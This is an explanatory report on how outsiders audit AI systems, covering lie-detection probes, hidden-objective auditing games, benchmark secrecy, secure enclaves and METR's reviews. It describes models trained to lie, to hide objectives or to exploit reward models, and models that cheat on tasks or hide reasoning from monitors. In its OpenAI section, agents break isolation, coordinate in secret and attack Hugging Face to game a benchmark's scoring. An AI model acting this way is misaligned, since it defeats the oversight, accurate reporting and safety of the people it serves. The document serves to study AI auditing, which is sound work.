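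The chance result also assumes that the auditor cannot compare the answers with anything else. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show how an auditor can detect manipulation using a second, trusted source of data about the system, even if that source does not match the official answers perfectly. An auditor of a public chatbot could get a second source by sending the same prompts from an ordinary customer's account.

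### Lies told on instruction

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labeled as honest or lies. In these transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

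The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The probes scored slightly lower with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data does not replace access. The 0.90 score includes word probabilities, so an outsider who sees only the text should expect 0.86. With 3,000 transcripts, larger probes raised the score by at most 0.035.

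However, the average depends heavily on Qwen.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Without Qwen, the two averages are 0.910 and 0.905, so for the other three models the extra transcripts helped about as much as the hidden layer. A regulator who based an access rule on Qwen might require internals that an auditor of Gemma could largely do without. But extra transcripts are harder to get than extra queries, because someone has to determine which replies are lies.

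### Unfamiliar lies

An auditor would rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question from a user who states a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks the wrong option on a hazardous multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribes its own character.

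With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. More access sometimes made the probes worse. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. More training transcripts also lowered the average on unfamiliar lies once the probes had access to hidden layers. The probes had probably learned to recognize a model following an instruction to deceive, which is little help in detecting lies told without such an instruction.

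Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same weakness in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They tested several types of probe on the same Mistral model, and each type averaged below 0.50 across four kinds of lie. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the model's internals contain a signal, but it differs from one kind of lie to another. On denials of hazardous knowledge, their standard linear probe scored at most 0.14, while Goyal and colleagues' probes reached 0.68 with full access. Both teams used the same model and benchmark, but they trained their probes on different data and in different ways. A score of 0.14 means the probe usually rated honest replies as more suspicious than lies. An auditor could correct this by reversing the scores, but would need labeled lies of that kind to know that the scores should be reversed.

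Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found errors in the labels for lies told under harmful requests. They also trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide a behavior and deny it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing would give 0.50. One widely used type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when models lied on instruction, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie.

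Cooney and colleagues also reran the code from the study that introduced this probe. The study had reported catching at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney's team found an error in how the code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. They could find the error because the original researchers had released their code and used an open model. If the same probe had run inside a company on a closed model, outsiders would have had only the reported figure of at least 96%.

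### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers at Anthropic tested human auditors in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it made no sense. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for giving auditors more access, because the teams with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

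This is weak evidence about how much access an auditor needs, since only one team worked without it. The game also cannot show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. The data included invented documents describing the reward models' flaws, so a team that searched the data well might have needed little else.

Nobody can rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama and released it with its training data, but they did not run a new game. The rebuilt model's flaws were harder to find through queries. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant had revealed something about its flaws in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but this almost never worked on the rebuilt one.

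*AuditBench* made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which investigated 56 models with hidden behaviors and made ten guesses about each. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target to continue. That tool needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped on some of the easier models, but they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average on the models trained hardest not to confess.

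Internals may still be useful despite these results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and often failed to follow up good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to the formats used in programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was faking solutions to coding tests. A human expert or a stronger agent might have made the connection. The best tool also required the target to continue raw text outside the chat format, which most chatbot accounts do not allow.

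### Confirming a finding with less access

Confirming a finding often takes less access than making it. If an auditor with the weights reports that a chatbot adds chocolate to recipes where it does not belong, anyone with an account can confirm the behavior by asking for a hundred recipes and counting how many have misplaced chocolate. But they could not tell from the recipes whether the model was trying to please a reward model, because they would see the same results if the training data contained too many desserts.

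An outsider can also confirm some lies using the Liars' Bench labeling method, which is to ask the model the same question several times in a neutral setting and compare the answers. This fails if the model conceals what it knows in every setting. An outsider cannot calculate a probe's score on a closed model, because that requires the model's internal activations. The lie-detection experiment is much easier to repeat because its models are open. Training all its probes took 458 hours of computing on single graphics processors.

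A company can also help outsiders check a rate without showing them its model's internals. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, analyze how much work an auditor can safely leave to a company it does not trust. Suppose a company claims that 3% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, but the true rate is 4%. The auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random, and the company labels the answer to each one. About 400 answers will be harmful, so to support its claim the company must mislabel about 100 of them. The auditor then picks 300 prompts at random, runs them and judges the answers. The chance that this check misses every false label is

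$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The auditor has judged 300 answers instead of 10,000. More generally, the number of evaluations the auditor needs to detect an error of size $g$ grows in proportion to $1/g$ instead of $1/g^2$. If the company cannot change its labels afterward, a second team could repeat the check by drawing its own 300 prompts.

The company must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check, and the model must stay the same throughout. The company and the auditor must also judge answers in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues have a version that allows some disagreement, but only if the error the auditor wants to detect is more than twice the average disagreement. If they differed on 1% of answers, the auditor could not use this version to tell whether the true rate was 3% or 4%.

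## Secret test questions: FrontierMath and the Virology Capabilities Test

A spot check of a company's labels works only if the company cannot predict which answers the auditor will examine. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators therefore keep some tests secret, and they also hide questions whose answers could help an attacker, so an outsider who doubts a published score usually cannot see the questions behind it.

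### Memorized answers

Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and published test questions can end up in it by accident. Researchers call this contamination. If a model can solve a share $a$ of a test's problems and has memorized the answers to a share $m$, it will score about

$$m + (1-m)\,a.$$

A model that can solve 10% of the problems and has memorized the answers to one in six would score 25%.

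According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), one study found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it covered. In a separate experiment the paper cites, contamination inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

Secret questions do not prevent every kind of score inflation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level, and a company could publish only that score.

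In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a public test built from real software problems, had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Secrecy might have kept the problems out of training data, but it would also have made the faulty checks harder to find. A secret test with the same faults could stay in use for years, because developers could not see why it marked their models' answers wrong.

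### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. About a fifth of the problems are at undergraduate level, two-fifths at graduate level and two-fifths at research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates from the results of a competition that an average team of people would score around 30%.

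OpenAI paid for the benchmark, apart from an early pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and the solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI can therefore stop a second team from rerunning one of these tests, even a test of a competitor's model.

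The public learned about this arrangement late. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch AI requested permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. It did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until early 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

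The same reply described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI also denied using them to guide the development of o3. Nobody outside the company could check either statement. A ban on training would not be enough, because a company that can score its own models on a test can keep whichever version does best.

Epoch AI planned the held-out set to give outsiders better evidence. OpenAI would get the questions for its 50 problems but not the solutions. Withholding the questions too would have been difficult, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the questions there. If a model did much worse on these 50 problems than on the others, contamination would be a likely reason.

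Fifty problems can reveal only a large difference, however. If a model can solve 25% of problems at this level, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.061,$$

or about 6 percentage points. Chance alone could put the score anywhere from about 13% to 37%, so a moderate amount of memorization would be hard to see.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems. Most rival models scored around 2% at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI reported that the publicly released version of o3 scored about 10%.

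Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and make several attempts), more computing power or a different set of problems. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, offered another explanation. It said the public o3 was a different model, "tuned for chat/product use".

| Explanation | What is established | What is still unknown |
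|---|---|---|
| Different model | The public o3 was not the model tested in December | How much this lowered the score |
| More computing power | OpenAI attributed its figure to aggressive computing settings | How much computing power it used per problem |
| Better scaffold | Nothing beyond Epoch AI's suggestion | What scaffold OpenAI used |
| Different problems | The benchmark had changed, and Epoch AI used a newer version with 290 problems | Whether OpenAI used the earlier version with 180, and how much harder the newer one was |

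The change in problems could not have caused the whole gap if the newer version included the original 180. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. A model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 additional problems would still solve 15.5% of the 290.

Memorization is not a convincing explanation either. OpenAI had most of the problems Epoch AI used, so a public model trained on them should have done well on Epoch AI's test too.

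BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's test therefore supports that figure, while the higher one apparently came from a model that OpenAI never released. The headline was misleading about the product people could eventually use, but not necessarily false about the model OpenAI had tested.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own setup. Epoch AI wrote that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. Access to the problems was not enough to reproduce the score, much as access to MIMIC was not enough to rebuild the published studies.

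All these scores are now out of date, because models have become far better at mathematics since early 2025. Epoch AI had already agreed by then to produce harder problems for OpenAI. OpenAI's ownership of the original 300 problems still matters to anyone who wants to check the old results.

### Questions from virology laboratories

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. The test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and the model must say what caused the problem or what to do next.

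SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made the Virology Capabilities Test. The team recruited virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience, and 68 of them together contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The final test had 322 questions, 101 of them without images. It covers standard methods that scientists use every day and leaves out material the team considered too hazardous.

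To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave questions to virologists with matching declared expertise, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

The virologists could know a good deal about their field and still score 22.1%, because the test's multiple-response format requires a person to select every correct option and no wrong ones. Someone who judges each option correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five options right on only $0.75^5 \approx 24\%$ of questions.

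The test's answers may also be wrong. Each one represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found several cases in which AI models consistently gave a different answer. Either the models or the virologists may have been wrong. A virologist could settle some of these cases by reading the questions, but would need access to the test.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with the company's biological content filters turned off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all the experts. SecureBio gave a margin of ±0.3 percentage points, which probably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the test's 322 questions are treated as a sample from a much larger pool of virology problems, the standard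 error could be as high as 2.8 points.

### Who can obtain the virology test

The VCT is available to AI companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biological risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The announcement gives no entry criteria or deadlines, whereas PhysioNet publishes its entry requirements and the contract users sign. A critic at a university could probably get the test, but a journalist would have little chance.

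Contamination seems a stronger reason than misuse for keeping this test secret. The questions concern ordinary methods, and a leaked question would be much less dangerous than a working jailbreak that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot. But the answers contain practical advice that beginners find hard to obtain, so there is some risk of misuse.

To protect its tests, SecureBio keeps held-out sets that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on those sets with their scores on the other questions. It adds canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. Companies may not train on the tests, and SecureBio does not give them the solutions to the private tests it runs for them. It also reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot target particular questions.

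Reporting only overall scores makes results harder to check because outsiders cannot make the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends. They also cannot tell whether a model improved across the whole test or only on questions about one technique. SecureBio could show the detailed results to approved researchers without publishing them.

Developers use different versions of these virology questions, so the scores are easy to misread. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses only the 101 text questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a secret set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, with a human baseline of 40%. A score of 35% would therefore be well above the experts' score on the original VCT but below the human baseline on OpenAI's set.

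SecureBio now publishes scores from many companies' models on a public dashboard, using the same settings for each model. This removes much of the confusion over versions, although readers still depend on one organization's measurements. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that it also ran the VCT before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Governments receive this kind of evidence mostly as advice. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes briefings for officials who work on national security and export controls, and for staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who work on biology-related standards. Beating virologists on written questions does not prove that a model can help a beginner succeed in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio are funding a study that compares beginners who have AI assistance with beginners who have only the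 internet.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

An evaluator who sends secret questions to a closed model has to trust the company not to store them. The company could instead give the outside evaluator the model's weights, but *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of a company doing this with a frontier model to protect a test's secrecy. Companies fear theft of the weights, which cost a great deal to produce, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out.

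A secure enclave offers a way around this. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, designed so that even the machine's owner and operators cannot read the data inside. OpenSAFELY's secure environment keeps patient records from researchers, but its operators still control the computers.

The evaluator and the company first agree on the software that the enclave will run. The chip then calculates a short code, or hash, from the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects. If someone had changed the software to copy out the questions, the hash would be different, and the evaluator would send nothing.

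When the hashes match, the company sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the results only to the people the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The two sides also need to approve each other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive passages but use only functions from an approved list in them, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator could then accept code without reading all of it.

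### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took 71 seconds. The rehearsal showed that the steps worked together, but neither side put real secrets at risk.

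In the summer of 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts.

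The pilots showed that organizations could use the method with a real commercial model and real secret questions. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Outsiders therefore have no result to reproduce.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), overstated the protection with its claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because rebuilding Gemini's software from public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code.

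Google's several roles make these gaps more important. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In the pilots, Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the chip's signature. Google would still have had to defeat protections built into Intel and NVIDIA chips, so using the enclave was much safer than sending Google the prompts directly. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent verification service, would require less trust in Google.

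The method is still unproven on the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was about a year old, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), and small enough to run on one graphics processor. Frontier models need many processors, and the timing of messages between them might reveal information about the model. The encryption should slow computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review are a much larger burden, and each new pair of organizations may have to repeat some of that work.

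Sealed tests could make audits easier to repeat. Prompts normally lose some of their value once an evaluator has sent them to a company, but prompts that stay sealed can be reused on the next model. AVERI could also give them to a second evaluator to run the same test. That evaluator would still need to know that Google had loaded the same weights. The chip's signature covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded separately, so the enclave would also have to record a hash of the weights.

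Similar software might help evaluators look for contamination directly. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project in which outsiders ran tests on a private training dataset held by the research group EleutherAI. A company could likewise let evaluators search its training data for their secret questions without either side seeing the other's files. The search would have to cover paraphrases and translations as well as exact wording.

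## METR's review at Anthropic and its investigation at OpenAI

A secure enclave can hide test questions from a company, but only helps when the audit is a test that a computer can run. Outsiders have to read internal records and question staff to judge a company's argument that its model is safe, or to find out why its AI agents attacked another company. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models for catastrophic risks, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. In August it reported on how AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider can rerun either assessment, because the two companies hold most of the evidence.

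### Anthropic's case and what METR saw

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, such as hiding a backdoor in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It also claimed more generally that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found no evidence of such goals, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them, and that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and plan ahead made serious harm very difficult.

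The reviewers judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported these claims. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small team the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The two sides talked in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. METR also drew on public evidence, including its own tests of the model.

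Anthropic sent METR its report on 11 February and received a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR also reviewed the revised version of 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the February one because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing both also lets readers see which criticisms in the first review are missing from the second.

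### Five redactions

Anthropic planned to remove five passages from the public version of its report. METR read all five and applied four tests.

| Test | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does the stated reason fit? | Mostly, with two quibbles about labels |
| Balance | Does the company's legitimate interest outweigh the public's interest in openness? | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
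| Materiality | Do the redactions affect the reviewers' disagreements with the report? | They had no large influence on the conclusions |

Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. One of these contained no intellectual property, though a footnote accurately described it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety", and METR would have added "operational security". These corrections are small, but they give outsiders a second opinion on Anthropic's reasons from people who read the redacted text.

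Materiality is the most useful of the tests, because a company can label a redaction correctly and still remove the fact its argument depends on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an example from an earlier pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had removed an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep both secret but considered them material, so the public report now mentions that the reviewers received them. The reviewers could not directly verify the computing estimate, however, so they had to trust Anthropic, and readers have to trust METR.

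The four tests apply only to text that Anthropic removed from its report, not to information it never included. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it revealed in private messages.

### Agreement with reservations

The reviewers rated the reasoning behind each claim, the adequacy of the information, and how much they agreed. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. The reviewers found no "critical" issues, which would have made them reject that conclusion.

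| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, February | Agreement, February | Reasoning, March | Agreement, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree | Sufficient | Agree |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issues | Uncertain | Significant issues | Uncertain |
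| Limited secret reasoning and planning make serious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree | Significant issues | Agree |

In both versions, METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and raises the same two main objections. The model might recognize that it was being tested and behave better than usual, and Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR also listed examples of misbehavior. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed behavior like this, they might also have missed something worse.

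METR accepted the conclusion although it doubted whether the tests would have caught a deceptive model. It says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone can check for such incidents, but reviewers who assess a model before its release will not have this evidence.

Readers can also judge many of the criticisms without seeing secret evidence, because they concern the logic of the public report. For example, Anthropic had tested whether the model hid its reasoning when doing mathematics. It argued that mathematics was among the subjects where hidden reasoning should help most, so a reassuring result there should apply more widely. METR replied that hiding its reasoning would be more useful to a model deciding whether to cheat, since a monitor might otherwise catch it.

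### Objections that METR dropped

METR dropped other objections for reasons that readers cannot examine. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. The reviewers objected that someone should find out why. Anthropic explained the cause in a private message, and METR dropped the objection.

Anthropic had also scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results and described a check by staff. In this case the reviewers could publish one useful detail, that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.

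In a private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

Readers are better served when the company adds the missing information to its report. METR's reviewers had asked how well the model did on a test of rare, deliberate failures, a test Anthropic considered unreliable. Anthropic first told them privately that the score was low, then added information to the March version of the report, and METR removed the issue entirely. In all, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions.

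Similarly, an earlier draft of the pilot review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version had three significant and nine minor, some of them new. METR attributes the drop partly to changes in Anthropic's report and partly to verbal or written answers. A shorter list could therefore mean that the company improved its argument or that it told the reviewers something in confidence. The 2026 review is easier to interpret because it marks each issue that private correspondence resolved.

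### Sixteen survey answers

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. In March, METR pointed out that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again, and the reviewers wondered whether the follow-up had pressured them.

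But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a follow-up published in May, reports that one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In March, the reviewers had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers, and they learned of the error only through further correspondence. Even then, they saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

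The survey had other weaknesses. The lowest answer available was "less than 50%", so people who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. The wording of one table, which covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", could have discouraged high estimates. METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but agreed with the conclusion because of METR's own tests and the model's record in public use.

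A table of 16 anonymous answers, before and after the follow-up, would have made the miscount immediately obvious while revealing very little about Anthropic's technology.

### Testing a company's private answers

The pilot included a more deliberate attempt to check what the company said in private. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and had not penalized it for reasoning openly about deception. The reviewers cannot publish the answers, but they asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong might object.

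The reviewers also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, but the reviewers had interviewed only one person by the time they published. They noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer's interview is weak reassurance. They got permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4, and this gave them a source outside the company.

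The checklist did expose one wrong answer. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company can evidently give a wrong answer without meaning to mislead, and a reader of the public report would not have known to ask for those details.

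A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic inspect each review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the pilot. In March 2026 it could redact sensitive details and veto the whole review. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor, and says none of its major conclusions depended on this. Anthropic had allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Anthropic still had the veto for the May review, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

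Outside review also remains optional. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### The terms at OpenAI

At Anthropic, the reviewers assessed an argument that the company had written. At OpenAI, they had to work out for themselves what had happened.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software using a specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. They could already produce the answers, and the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the scoring worked so that they could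 cheat. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

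- Which models took part, and was the company using them only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents try to conceal what they did?
- How did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehavior?

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. It also limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after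 13 July.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also limited them to thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets.

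METR's team could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either. The team could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same again.

### What each visit added

The first visit, at the end of July, began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with the full record of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a much broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take too long.

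On the second visit, in early August, METR's team decoded many of the files that agents had shared and worked out roughly when each action had happened. To measure how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts available to METR covered roughly 30% of the activity.

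OpenAI invited the team back in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, so its staff no longer had to decide which ones were relevant. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. Based on these 99 matches, the true share of messages that could be traced in one of these ways is plausibly between about 95% and nearly 100%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

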